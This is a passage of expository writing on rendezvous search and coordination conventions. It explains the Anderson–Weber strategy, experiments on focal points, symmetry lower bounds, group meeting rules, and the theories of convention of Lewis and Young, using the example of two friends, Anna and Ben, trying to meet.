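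Long experience of a partner may not solve the problem either. Goyal and Janssen discuss a theorem by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Such players eventually predict each other correctly if their initial beliefs give enough weight to what the other really does. Suppose that Ben always waits at the fountain. Anna is certain that he will one day switch to the station for good, and every morning she thinks he will probably switch that day. She therefore keeps waiting at the station, however often he fails to arrive. Her initial beliefs gave no weight to the possibility that Ben would stay at the fountain for ever, so no amount of evidence can convince her of it. Since a player can imagine more strategies than any set of beliefs can give positive weight to, Goyal and Janssen argue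 that beliefs of the right kind already contain a convention about which strategies are normal.

### How a little conflict can help

Bhaskar calculates how rival conventions affect coordination. Two players play a game twice, and in each round they succeed only by taking different roles. Each tosses a coin to choose a role in the first round. If they succeed, one convention tells them to keep their roles in the second round and another tells them to swap. If they fail, they toss again. Players who share either convention succeed with probability 1/2 in the first round and 3/4 in the second, or 1.25 times on average. (Bhaskar's payoff table gives 1.5, which does not fit these probabilities.) Players with different conventions always fail in the second round after succeeding in the first, so they succeed only 0.75 times on average. If nothing favours either convention, each player may as well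 choose one at random. They then succeed once on average, the same as if both had ignored the first round and tossed again.

A conflict of interest can break this tie. Bhaskar mentions the old problem of who should ring back when a telephone call is cut off. If both ring, both find the line engaged, and if both wait, the call is not restored. Suppose the line drops twice, and ringing back costs a little, so that a restored call is worth 2 to the person who waited and 1 to the person who rang.

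If the same person has to ring both times, whoever waits successfully the first time also gets the better role the second time, which makes waiting more attractive. In the equilibrium that follows from Bhaskar's model, each person waits with probability 5/7, and the first call is restored only 41 per cent of the time. If they swap roles instead, each gets a total of 3 from two restored calls, whoever rings first. Neither has a reason to hold out for the better role, so each rings or waits with equal probability, and they restore the first call half the time. Both are better off swapping, so they have a reason to choose that convention.

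The result holds however small the conflict is. When the game lasts for a fixed number of rounds, a single convention is best for almost every rate at which players discount the future. But if the game never ends, a single convention is best only if the players are impatient enough. Patient players can even out their payoffs in many ways, so they again have to choose among equally good conventions.

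### Whether uniqueness is enough

Friends who stop as soon as they meet never have to choose between returning and alternating, so they avoid many of these ties. Kuusisto and Rönnholm argue for two places that rational players should adopt a rule if it is the only best one. The same argument applies to any number of places except four. Players who both follow the best rule never have a mixed miss, so the ambiguity between the fountain and the museum does not arise either.

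With four places, two friends can each follow a rule from a best plan and still miss each other, because there is more than one such rule. Suppose Anna uses wait-or-move, tossing a coin after each miss between the two places where they started. Ben tries new places first and, if only one of them went somewhere new, goes to that place next. Either rule can belong to a plan with the best average, 2½ rounds, if both friends follow it. But if Anna starts at the station and Ben at the fountain, she spends round 2 at one of those two places while he goes to the museum or the market. In round 3 he returns to his new place, while she again chooses between the station and the fountain, so they are certain to miss both times. The average times give them no reason to prefer either rule. They might both choose wait-or-move because it is simpler and also works for six or more places, but then they would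 be relying on a focal point to choose the rule.

The friends also need to agree on whether to minimize the average time to meet or the time within which they are certain to meet. With seven places, wait-or-move is the only rule with the shortest average, and loop avoidance is the only rule with the shortest guaranteed time. If Anna cares about the average and Ben cares about the guarantee, they will follow different rules and, after their first miss, are sure to miss again in round 2. With three or five places this can't happen, because loop avoidance is best by both standards.

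### Do people find the best rule?

A unique best rule helps only if both people find it and expect each other to find it. In *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, Blume and Gneezy (2000) found evidence that people learn optimally when the experimenters limited both the information people had and the thinking the task required. They also found that irrelevant information or a more complex task could keep people from using the optimal strategy, even when there was only one.

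One task used a disc with nine equal sectors, two of them marked. The seven unmarked sectors form two stretches between the marks, and since seven is odd, one stretch has an odd number of sectors and therefore a middle one. Two players could be sure to match by both choosing that middle sector, but nobody did.

Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, tried to find out why. People may have failed to notice the special sector, or they may have noticed it but doubted that their partners would. The new disc had five equal sectors, two black and three white. One white sector was unlike any other. It lay between the black sectors if they were separated, and opposite them if they were next to each other. The experimenters turned the disc at random, and flipped it half the time, before the second player saw it, so players could not use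 rules such as "the top one" or "the one to the left of the black".

The problem is much like Anna and Ben's with five places after one miss. The black sectors correspond to the two tried places, although the experimenters coloured them in advance. Two players match half the time if they both choose black, as under wait-or-move, and always if they both choose the special white sector.

Groups of 30 students at the Technion in Israel played for 20 shekels (about five dollars at the time) per match. Some tried to choose the same sector as a partner. Others played alone, choosing a sector and then trying to choose the same one again after the experimenter had turned the disc. Playing alone removes any doubt about what a partner will notice. The table gives first choices.

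| Black sectors | Chose the special sector with a partner | Chose it when playing against themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Separated | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Next to each other | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

Both explanations seem to be right. Many people did not choose the special sector even when playing alone, so they had probably not noticed it. But fewer chose it with a partner, which suggests that some noticed it but did not trust their partner to notice it too. The groups were small enough to leave this difference uncertain. For separated sectors, the chance of so large a gap arising by luck was about 6 per cent. That chance became far smaller when Blume and Gneezy added 80 people from another part of the study who had faced essentially the same task with a partner.

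Of those 80, 18 chose the special sector, 56 chose a black one and 6 chose another white one. Someone paired with a random member of this group would match about 22 per cent of the time by choosing the special sector and 35 per cent of the time by choosing a black one. People who saw the perfect solution but chose black instead therefore made the better choice. Two random members of the group would match about 30 per cent of the time, less often than if everyone had chosen black.

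Practice against oneself had a large effect. After two rounds alone with the separated black sectors, and no feedback, 24 of 30 people chose the special sector with a partner. Another group played with a partner first and then chose the special sector in only 30 of their 60 choices alone. Blume and Gneezy suggest that playing both parts makes people look at the task from the other side, which they may not do unprompted. People were also more likely to choose the special sector when they knew their partner had chosen to play the disc game instead of taking an alternative. They could read that decision as a sign that the partner had seen the solution.

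These results give us less reason to think that people act on the argument from uniqueness. Anna may see that the museum is the only place left and still go back to the station or the fountain, because she doubts that Ben has seen it too. With three places, the leftover one is probably easy to notice. With five, friends who use loop avoidance give up an even chance of meeting in round 2 for a one-in-three chance, in return for a guarantee of meeting by round 3. If each doubts that the other has thought that far ahead, wait-or-move may be the better choice for both, even though it is slower on average than loop avoidance.

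## Searching when the other person cannot be seen

Loop avoidance and wait-or-move work only if each friend knows where the other went. Under minimal visibility, with three or more places, neither friend can deliberately choose a place that nobody has tried or one where the other has been.

Until the friends meet, they learn the same thing in every round, that the other person isn't there. Bonamy, Pilipczuk and Sereni (2020), in *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph*, point out that this information cannot help either friend choose where to look next. Each may as well plan a whole itinerary before starting and never change it.

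### The telephone problem

Alpern posed this problem at the end of a talk in Vienna in 1976. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2026), in *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations*, quote the original version, which has telephones instead of meeting places. Two rooms each contain n telephones, scattered at random, and a wire joins each telephone in one room to one in the other. At each tick of a clock, a person in each room picks up a telephone and says hello. They want to pick up connected telephones as soon as possible.

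*Ten Open Problems in Rendezvous Search* (Alpern, 2013) describes two friends who have agreed to meet for lunch at the Mozart Café in Vienna on January 1, 2000. When they arrive, each learns that the city has several cafés of that name. Each friend can go to one café a day, and they keep trying until they meet. Alpern sees these repeated attempts as the main difference from Schelling's puzzles, in which people choose only once.

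The places look alike, so each friend can only number them privately. Anna's "café 1" may be Ben's "café 3", and every way of matching her numbers with his is equally likely. If both pick one of the n places at random every day, they take n days on average to meet.

### One waits and the other searches

They could meet much sooner if they had agreed on roles. Suppose Anna stays in one place while Ben visits each of the n places once, in random order. He is equally likely to find her in any round from 1 to n, so the average is (n + 1)/2 rounds. With five cafés, that is three days on average and five at most. Researchers call this plan "wait for mommy", after the advice parents give to small children.

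No other plan has a lower average. Dani, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Codes, Lower Bounds, and Phase Transitions in the Symmetric Rendezvous Problem*, give a short proof, which they take from earlier work by Anderson and Weber. Whatever Anna and Ben do, their private numberings match at random, so they are in the same place in any given round with probability 1/n. The chance that this has happened at least once in the first t rounds is at most t/n, so the chance that they are still apart is at least 1 − t/n. Adding up the chances that each round will be needed gives a lower bound on the average. With four places it is

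1 + 3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 2½,

and with n places the same sum is (n + 1)/2.

Waiting and searching reaches this bound because Anna never moves and Ben never visits a place twice, so in n rounds he would find her exactly once for every matching of their numbers. Under most other plans, the friends would meet several times for some matchings and never for others. The extra meetings don't help, since the friends stop at the first one.

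Safety campaigns give people such roles in advance. Parks Canada's *Hug a tree* tells children who get lost in the woods to stay in one place, so that only the searchers move. Some termites divide the roles similarly. After a male and a female pair up, they run in tandem to look for a nest site and sometimes lose each other. For *Adaptive switch to sexually dimorphic movements by partner-seeking termites*, Mizumoto and Dobata (2019) removed one partner from pairs of two species and filmed the other. Females mostly stood still, while males kept moving.

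In simulations based on these movements, pairs in which only the female paused found each other more often than pairs in which both sexes moved as they had before pairing, except in very short searches. When real pairs lost each other by accident, 91 per cent of searches in one species and 79 per cent in the other ended in a reunion within the range of search times in which the female's pausing helped. Both sexes had moved about actively before pairing, when a partner could be anywhere, and they gradually returned to that behaviour over about half an hour after a separation.

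### Why two friends cannot both follow the plan

Anna and Ben have no such difference to go by. Alpern imagines that both have read a book that tells people what to do when they lose each other. The book cannot say "Anna waits and Ben searches", because it has to advise any two readers. Weber also rules out instructions such as "the older person waits", because the readers may know nothing about each other. If the book tells its readers to wait, both wait for ever unless they start in the same place.

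Telling both readers to search does not solve the problem either. Suppose the instruction in the book is "Visit the places in your own order, then start again." Anna goes to the station, the fountain and the museum, and Ben goes to the fountain, the museum and the station. He is always one stop ahead of her, so they never meet.

No fixed list of moves can prevent this, however long or irregular it is. Any rule that doesn't use chance gives both friends the same list of numbers to visit, such as 1, 3, 3, 2 and so on. They meet only when the number for that round stands for the same place in both numberings. If no number does, they miss each other in every round. With three places, no number matches in two of the six ways of pairing the numberings, so one pair of friends in three never meets. With four places it is 9 ways out of 24, and with many places the share is about 37 per cent (1/e,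 where e is about 2.718). The average time to meet is therefore infinite, so the book's instructions have to involve chance.

### The Anderson–Weber strategy

Anderson and Weber (1990), in *The rendezvous problem on discrete locations*, proposed a three-step strategy that assigns the roles at random, repeatedly if necessary.

1. In round 1, go to a place at random and call it home.
2. If you don't meet, treat the next n − 1 rounds as a block. With probability p, stay at home for the whole block. Otherwise visit each of the other n − 1 places once, in random order.
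3. If you still haven't met at the end of the block, choose again between staying and touring, independently of what you did before.

If one friend stays and the other tours, they will meet within the block. If both stay, they will not meet, and if both tour, they may. With two places, a block lasts one round and the best value of p is 1/2, so each friend tosses a coin, which is also the best strategy for walkers on a pavement.

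With three places, each block lasts two rounds. Suppose Anna's home is the station and Ben's is the fountain. If both tour, she visits the fountain and the museum while he visits the station and the museum. They can meet only at the museum, and half the time they do, because they go there in the same round. The table shows the possibilities for p = 1/3, the best value.

| In the block | Probability | Chance of meeting | Average rounds if they meet |
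|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 1/9 | 0 | – |
| One stays, the other tours | 4/9 | 1 | 1½ |
| Both tour | 4/9 | 1/2 | 1½ |

Let T be the average number of rounds they need once they have started in different places. A block without a meeting uses up two rounds and leaves them where they began, so

T = 1/9 × (2 + T) + 4/9 × 1½ + 4/9 × (½ × 1½ + ½ × (2 + T)).

This gives T = 5/2, whereas a fair coin would give 2.7 rounds. The fair coin makes both friends stay too often. If both stay, they cannot meet during that block, but if both tour, they still meet half the time.

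Authors count these rounds in different ways. Weber's 5/2 starts after a first miss, and Cembrano and colleagues call the first attempt time 0. The expected coordination time counts the first attempt as round 1. One round is always needed, and two-thirds of pairs then need another 5/2 on average, so it is

1 + 2/3 × 5/2 = 8/3 rounds.

With complete visibility, two people searching the same three places meet after 5/3 rounds on average. Not seeing each other therefore adds exactly one round to the average and removes the guarantee of meeting by round 2. Under Anderson and Weber's strategy, four in nine pairs are still apart after round 2, and two in nine after round 3.

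### Sight and roles compared

The table gives the expected coordination time for several numbers of places. The complete visibility column uses the best rule for each number.

| Places | Fixed roles, cannot see | No roles, can see | No roles, cannot see: Anderson–Weber | No roles, cannot see: random every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 4 |
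| 5 | 3 | 2.33 | 4.38 | 5 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 2.98 | about 83 | 100 |

With two places, having roles helps friends more than seeing each other does. With four, the two help equally, and with three, five or more, seeing helps more. Friends who can see each other take fewer than 3 rounds on average to meet, however many places there are, but if they can't, the average grows in proportion to the number of places, even if they have roles.

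When n is large, the best staying probability is about 0.2475, and the friends take about 0.829n rounds to meet on average. In each block, both friends stay about 6 per cent of the time, one stays and the other tours 37 per cent of the time, and both tour 57 per cent of the time. They always meet if only one tours and meet 63 per cent of the time if both tour, so about 73 per cent of blocks end in a meeting.

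Even a little communication would change these figures. In notes on the 1990 paper, Weber says that people who can leave the message "I was here" in each room can meet in an average time proportional to √n, and that more elaborate messages can improve this only by a constant factor. The square root probably arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Once two people have each visited a small multiple of √n rooms, they have very likely visited one in common, and the messages let both of them recognise it.

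### Two and three places: the strategy is optimal

Anderson and Weber proved that their strategy is the best one for two places. They also thought they had a proof for three, but it contained an error. Weber completed a correct proof in 2006, posted it as *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K₃* (2009) and published it in a journal in 2012. (K₃ is the mathematical name for three points with a direct link between every two.)

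The proof starts from a table of meeting times. Each row is an itinerary Anna could follow for the first k rounds, each column is one Ben could follow, and each entry is the round in which they would meet. A strategy gives every itinerary a probability, and both friends must use the same probabilities. The average meeting time is then the average of the entries, weighted by the probability of each pair of itineraries.

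The lowest average is hard to find directly because some strategies, such as picking at random in every round, beat all their slight variations without being the best overall. Weber therefore lowered some of the entries to get a table that has no such strategies, and for which the lowest average can be calculated. This equals the average that Anderson and Weber's strategy achieves with the true entries. Lowering entries can never raise a strategy's average, so no strategy can do better with the true ones.

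Weber also found that the strategy is not best for every deadline. Of the pairs who start in different places and use it, one in nine is still apart after four more rounds, compared with one in ten for another strategy.

### Four or more places: the strategy can be beaten

For almost twenty years, nobody found a better strategy for four places than Anderson and Weber's. Weber then presented one in *The Anderson–Weber strategy is not optimal for symmetric rendezvous search on K₄* (2009). Under the original strategy, a player who tours several times chooses a new random order each time. Weber's improvement links the orders, so that a player who tours in four consecutive blocks uses either four different orders or the same order in exactly three of the four. To check the result, Weber compared 1,585 possible itineraries. The gain was about 0.00011 rounds out of 3.57, counted from a random start.

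This method could not show what happens with five places because the calculations become too large. Cembrano and colleagues found a simpler change, which they call First-Same-or-Different, that works for any number of places from four up. It divides the blocks into groups of three and differs from the original strategy only for a player who tours in all three blocks of a group. That player chooses the first two tours at random and then looks at where each one began.

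- If both tours began at the same place, the third begins there too.
- If they began at different places, the third begins somewhere else again.

The rest of the third tour is random. The first stops of the three tours are therefore either all the same or all different.

This repeats the idea of waiting and searching on a larger scale. Suppose Anna begins all three tours at the museum, while Ben begins his at three different places. In their first stops, she is waiting and he is searching, so they have a good chance of meeting at the museum at the start of a block. When tours are chosen independently, a person often has two first stops the same and one different, and so neither properly waits nor properly searches.

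With four places, First-Same-or-Different lowers the expected coordination time from 3.5685 to 3.5676 rounds, which saves about 80 seconds if the friends try one Mozart Café a day. The saving is small partly because both friends tour in three given blocks only about one time in ten, and many of those who do have met before the third tour. With five places, the saving is at least 0.0007 rounds. Beyond that, the saving that Cembrano and colleagues can guarantee shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the eighth power of the number of places, and with ten places it is only one or two millionths of a round.

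Friends lost in a shopping centre can ignore the difference. The result matters for the theory because it shows that the obvious way of using chance to assign roles, though best for two and three places, is not quite the best in general.

### What it costs to have no roles

Friends without roles seem bound to take longer to meet than friends with them, but this is hard to prove for every number of places. Bonamy and colleagues proved it by considering wasted coincidences, which are meetings after the first. If two friends each tour the same three cafés in a random order, without stopping when they meet, their orders can line up in six ways. One brings them together three times, three bring them together once, and two never do. The average is one meeting, because there are three rounds with a one-third chance in each. But one pair in three never meets, whereas a searcher always finds a friend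 who waits.

The general proof considers itineraries for the first n rounds. Bonamy and colleagues call an itinerary passive if it visits at most half the places, and active if it visits more. Suppose that the friends' shared strategy produces an active itinerary with probability a. Both itineraries are then of the same kind with probability

a² + (1 − a)²,

which, like the chance of a miss with two cafés, is never less than 1/2. When both itineraries are of the same kind, the number of coincidences still averages one but varies from case to case. Bonamy and colleagues show that it is zero with at least some fixed probability β, however many places there are.

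This raises the lower bound for friends with roles. In that bound, the chance of still being apart after t rounds could fall all the way to zero as t approached n. For two itineraries of the same kind it cannot fall below β, which adds at least β²n/2 rounds to the average. At least half of all pairs pay this cost. Putting numbers to each step, Bonamy and colleagues prove that two people who follow the same strategy need at least

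(n + 1)/2 + n/2³⁶ rounds

on average. The second term is tiny, since 2³⁶ is about 69 billion. With 100 places it comes to less than two billionths of a round, while the best strategy known takes about 33 rounds longer than fixed roles. The proof establishes that there is a cost but says almost nothing about its size.

For large n, Dani and colleagues had already proved a much stronger bound of about 0.639n. For each deadline up to n rounds, they worked out the smallest share of pairs that any shared strategy can leave apart. After n rounds, for example, that share is about 27 per cent. A version of Anderson and Weber's strategy achieves the smallest share for each deadline, but each deadline needs a different staying probability, so no single version achieves them all. The best average for large n therefore lies between about 0.639n and 0.829n, compared with 0.5n for friends with roles.

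### Almost certain to meet within 4n rounds

Dani and colleagues also asked how soon friends without roles can be almost certain of meeting. Repeating Anderson and Weber's blocks always leaves some pairs apart, and after about 4n rounds roughly 0.5 per cent of pairs still haven't met, however large n is. Dani and colleagues found another strategy whose failure rate after 4n rounds falls towards zero as n grows.

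In this strategy, each friend picks a schedule at random from a list. Any two different schedules on the list contain enough rounds in which one friend stays at home while the other visits every place. For three places, the construction gives the following list, where H is a friend's home and X and Y are that friend's private names for the other two places.

| Schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
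|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | H | H | H | H | X | Y | Y | X |
| Second | H | H | X | Y | H | H | Y | X |
| Third | H | X | H | Y | H | Y | H | X |

Suppose Anna draws the first schedule and Ben draws the second. In rounds 3 and 4 she stays at home while he visits both places other than his own home, so he finds her if they haven't already met. Any two different schedules work the same way. The friends can fail to meet only if they draw the same schedule, and longer lists make this less likely.

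No shared strategy can be almost certain to succeed in fewer than 4n rounds. Suppose each friend waits with probability w in a given round. The probability that Anna waits while Ben searches is then w(1 − w), which is at most 1/4. A complete search needs about n such rounds, so the friends need about 4n rounds to be nearly sure of completing one.

Meeting is "almost certain" only as n grows without limit, and the chance improves very slowly. With three places, the friends draw the same schedule a third of the time, and in a third of those cases their private names for the places keep them apart, so one pair in nine has still not met after eight rounds. Anderson and Weber's strategy leaves only about 2.5 per cent apart after seven. With a million places, the list has 22 schedules and a failure rate of about 1.7 per cent, more than three times that of Anderson and Weber's strategy over the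 same period. By the same calculation, the list does better only when there are more than 10²⁰ places. Its average meeting time of about 1.06n is also worse than that of picking at random, though Dani and colleagues describe a variant that reduces it to 0.97n.

### What nobody has proved

Nobody knows the best strategy for any number of places above three. Anderson and Weber conjectured that 0.829n is the best possible average when n is very large. Cembrano and colleagues still list the conjecture as open in 2026, and the tiny gains they can guarantee do not contradict it. Nobody has also proved that the best average always rises with the number of places. This needs a proof because it is false for friends who can see each other, who meet sooner with five places than with four.

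The model leaves out some things that matter in a real search. Alpern lists two among the open problems: people may start searching at different times, so their rounds do not line up, and they may eventually give up because they think the other person never came. People can also overlook each other in the same place. Weber conjectures, but has not proved, that Anderson and Weber's strategy for three places is still the best one when this can happen.

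There seem to be no laboratory experiments in which two people play this game, searching among places that look alike until they meet. In the nearest study, *A Game of Hide and Seek*, one person hid items and another looked for them. In the first experiment, searchers needed 62 clicks to find all 50 items when the two were cooperating and 97 when they were competing. Hiders made the items easier to find when they were cooperating. But only one person searched, so the pair did not have to decide who should wait.

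A 2006 television programme came closer to the real situation. ABC News sent six pairs of strangers to different parts of Manhattan and asked them to find one another without any clues (*Mission Impossible*, 2006). All six pairs began by thinking of landmarks and transport hubs, such as the Empire State Building and Grand Central Station. They were looking for focal points, which the telephone problem rules out by making all the places alike. It is therefore unknown how often people who have lost each other choose to wait, or whether they alternate between waiting and searching in roughly the proportions that Anderson and Weber recommend.

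## Differences between people, groups and conventions

Anderson and Weber's strategy uses chance to decide who waits and who searches. If two people already share a way to decide this, they don't need chance. Suppose two walkers both know that the older one stays put and the younger one goes around. If they block each other once, they are sure to pass on the next try.

### A known ranking

Goranko and colleagues prove that a ranking solves every game in which all players succeed or fail together, regardless of the number of players, as long as they all know the ranking and share a rule for using it. Under complete visibility, n players then succeed within n rounds.

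In round 1 everyone chooses at random. If they fail to coordinate, the top-ranked player repeats that choice in every later round. The others have seen it, so they drop options that cannot succeed with it. This leaves a smaller game for n − 1 players, in which the second-ranked player's next choice becomes permanent in the same way. Each round fixes at least one more player's choice, so by round n the lowest-ranked player only has to choose an option that completes the combination.

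Friends looking for each other need only two rounds, because everyone can go straight to the top-ranked person's place. The full n rounds may be necessary when choices depend on each other in a chain. Suppose Clara picks a country, Anna a city and Ben a street, and they succeed only if the city is in the country and the street is in the city. Anna has to see Clara's country before she can be sure of picking a suitable city, and Ben has to see Anna's city before he can be sure of his street.

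The bound on the number of rounds rises when players see less. If they see only the players whose current choices fit with their own, each has to search for the higher-ranked players. The top-ranked player waits while the second tries one option after another, then the third does the same, and so on. With n players and at most m options each, this takes up to 1 + (m − 1)(n − 1) rounds.

Under minimal visibility, players don't notice a partial success. The top-ranked player still stays put, but the others have to work through every combination of their choices, as if trying to open a bicycle lock. One player changes every round, the next changes only when the first has tried every option, and so on. A group of n friends choosing among m places may need mⁿ⁻¹ rounds. The table gives the bounds for three cases.

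| | Complete visibility | Seeing only those who match | Minimal visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 friends, 5 places | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 friends, 4 places | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 friends, 10 places | 5 | 37 | 10,000 |

The first two columns hold for every game of that size, so groups of friends can often do better. In the middle column, for example, the top-ranked friend could stay put while everyone else searches at once, and they would all find that friend within m rounds.

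Friends who lose each other need to share a rule for who searches and who waits, even if they agree on how they rank, for example by age. Anna and Ben may both know that Anna is older, but if she thinks the younger person should search, and he thinks the older person should because she knows the town better, both of them wait.

### Different patience

A difference between two people can also help when neither knows about it. A player's *patience threshold* is the number of rounds they will repeat a choice before changing it, if nothing they can see has changed. Suppose Anna's threshold is 2 and Ben's is 4, and they block each other on the north side of the pavement.

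| Round | Anna (threshold 2) | Ben (threshold 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | north | blocked |
| 2 | north | north | blocked |
| 3 | south | north | they pass |

Ben would have moved in round 5, but Anna runs out of patience first. The result would be the same if his threshold were 3 or 300. For larger groups with complete visibility and different thresholds, Goranko and colleagues give a bound of one round more than the sum of all the thresholds except the largest. For Anna and Ben, that is 2 + 1 = 3 rounds.

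If Ben's threshold is also 2, the walkers again switch sides together in rounds 3, 5, 7 and so on. Goranko and colleagues think different thresholds are a reasonable assumption when people can move at any moment, since they are unlikely to lose patience at exactly the same time. On a pavement, though, the gap between those times still has to be longer than the reaction delay.

The fair coin works in a similar way. Tossing it after every miss amounts to drawing a threshold at random, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Two people draw the same threshold with probability

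1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

If they do, they move together, miss again and draw new thresholds.

Different thresholds do not guarantee that friends will meet when they cannot see each other and have three or more places to search. Suppose Anna and Ben still have thresholds of 2 and 4, and each goes to any other place when their patience runs out. They could move as follows.

| Rounds | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
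|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | station | museum | station | fountain |
| Ben | fountain | fountain | museum | museum |

In round 9 Anna goes back to the station and Ben to the fountain, and they can repeat the same eight rounds forever. Ben's patience doesn't help Anna, because she doesn't know where he is waiting. She would be sure to find him if she visited all three places before returning to any and he stayed in each place at least three times as long as she did. In effect, Ben would then be the one who waits and Anna the one who searches.

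### Why three friends can be easier to bring together than two

Suppose Clara joins Anna and Ben, and all three are trying to meet at one of two cafés. At least two of them will inevitably choose the same café in round 1. Goranko and colleagues use this case to show how a simple rule can guarantee success. Each person stays if they find somebody and moves if they are alone, so anyone who is alone in round 1 joins the other two in round 2.

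The symmetry argument that dooms two friends does not apply here, because no exchange of names can turn a person who is alone into one of a pair. The three friends all choose the same café in round 1 with probability 1/4, so their average is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75 rounds,

compared with 2 rounds for two friends.

With more people or places, the rule becomes "join the largest group, and stay if you are already in it". This usually requires that everyone can see all the groups to compare them. Five people with three meeting places are sure to meet within three rounds. If they start as two pairs and one person alone, that person joins one of the pairs, and the other pair then joins the resulting group of three.

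The rule stalls if everyone is in a group of the same size. When four people split evenly between two cafés, each is already in a largest group, so nobody moves. Goranko and colleagues suggest choosing at random in such cases, perhaps after waiting for a while. If all four toss coins, they are back where they started, with a 1/8 chance of all meeting, a 1/2 chance of a three-to-one split and a 3/8 chance of another even split. Their average time T then satisfies

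T = 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 3/8 × T,

which gives 2.4 rounds. The table applies the same rule to small groups with two cafés.

| People | Average rounds | Guaranteed within |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | never |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | never |
| 5 | 1.94 | 2 |

An odd number of people cannot split evenly between two cafés, so they always have a larger group to join.

Unlike in the basic model, people who find each other can talk. If they can also stay in touch afterwards, for example by exchanging phone numbers, each group can send one person to search while the rest wait in one place. When there are more people than places, at least two people meet in the first round, and Goranko and colleagues show that everyone can then be together within m + 1 rounds.

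Groups that split up to look for each other can keep missing each other if their members don't stay in touch. Suppose Anna and Ben are at the east café, and Clara and David are at the west one. Ben goes to look in the west while David goes to look in the east. Ben finds Clara and David finds Anna, but the four are still split between two cafés. The new pairs can make the same mistake again unless the searchers phone their old partners, tell them whom they have found and agree on one café for everybody.

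### Lewis on convention

Strangers on a pavement usually have no ranking, no third person to join and no knowledge of each other's patience, but they may share a rule learned from other people. David Lewis's main example of such a rule concerns dropped telephone calls, which Bhaskar also mentions, where exactly one person should ring back.

| | Ben: call back | Ben: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: call back** | both find the line engaged | they talk |
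| **Anna: wait** | they talk | silence |

Lewis recalls in *Convention* that the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. Residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller would call back while the other person waited. New residents heard about the rule or learned it from experience, and it lasted about ten years, until the cut-offs stopped.

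Both people follow the same rule, "call back if you made the call, otherwise wait", but it leads them to do different things. Lewis notes that other rules would have worked almost as well. The person who received the call could have rung back, or the older person, or the one whose name came first alphabetically. The actual rule was slightly more convenient because the caller was more likely to remember the number.

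Lewis first defines a convention by three conditions. Among the members of some population, in some situation that keeps arising:

- everyone follows the regularity;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
- everyone prefers to follow it provided that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and following the regularity solves it.

Lewis counts a shared way of acting as a convention only if anyone who departed from it alone would be worse off, and nobody wishes that someone else had acted differently. Suppose the guests at a party all dress alike, but some of them would enjoy having a badly dressed minority to sneer at. No guest wants to dress differently, so this is an equilibrium, but it is not a convention because some guests wish that others had dressed badly.

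Driving on the right in the United States is a convention, even though the police punish people who drive on the left. Lewis argues that the punishment doesn't change this, because drivers would use the left if they expected everyone else to.

Lewis's fuller definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), adds that all this must be common knowledge and that some other regularity could have done the job. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that people need not know about the alternative. An isolated society might believe that its language is the only possible one and still speak it by convention. Similarly, walkers might keep right all their lives without thinking that they could all keep left. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, objects that some conventions, such as sending thank-you notes after a dinner party, survive even though few people follow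 them. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions, but not widespread neglect.

### From precedent to convention

Lewis explains conventions by precedent. If Anna called back last time and it worked, that solution stands out the next time a call drops. She may call back because she tends to repeat what worked, expects Ben to do so, or thinks he expects it of her. Crawford and Haller's players also relied on precedent, but within a single game between the same people. Lewis extends the idea to people who have never met.

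Even a made-up precedent can help people coordinate. Lewis imagines telling a friend about some people who lost each other in the subway and happened to meet again at Charles Street. If he and his friend are separated in the same way the next day, both may go to Charles Street, whether or not the story was true.

Strangers can coordinate even if they know different precedents. A driver who has crossed the United States and seen nearly everyone keep right can infer that an oncoming driver has seen much the same, though perhaps never the same cars. Each driver who then keeps right adds another precedent for others to follow. This explains how a convention lasts, but not how it starts among people who do not yet agree.

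### How a convention can arise among strangers

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) gives the best-known model of this process. Different people play the same coordination game again and again. Each knows only part of what others did before and chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. They need very little rationality and no common knowledge.

In a simple model, "keep right" could spread by imitation. Suppose each walker in a large town remembers five random people from the previous week and keeps to the side most of them used. If 60 per cent kept right last week, a sample of five has a right-keeping majority about 68 per cent of the time, so 68 per cent keep right this week. The share then rises to 81 per cent, 95 per cent and 99.9 per cent over the next three weeks. If 60 per cent had started on the left, the town would have ended up keeping left. If the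 town starts evenly split, a small chance majority is enough to start the process.

A habit of keeping right hardly helps at first. When 60 per cent of walkers keep right and the rest keep left, two random walkers pass at the first attempt with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if everyone chose a side at random. But a walker who keeps right already succeeds 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for one who keeps left.

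Once everyone keeps right, every sample contains only right-keepers, and without mistakes nobody would ever change. With mistakes, a town can switch if enough people happen to keep left at about the same time. Young proves that if mistakes are very rare, one equilibrium typically prevails almost all the time in the long run, namely the one that takes the most mistakes to upset. If left and right are equally good, they are also equally hard to upset, so neither has an advantage. The model predicts that a town will keep to one side for a very long time, but not which side.

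A convention is easier to upset if it treats some people badly. In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) uses a closely related model to study property in marriage. Sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other spouse, joint ownership is worth 3 to each, and a couple who disagree get nothing.

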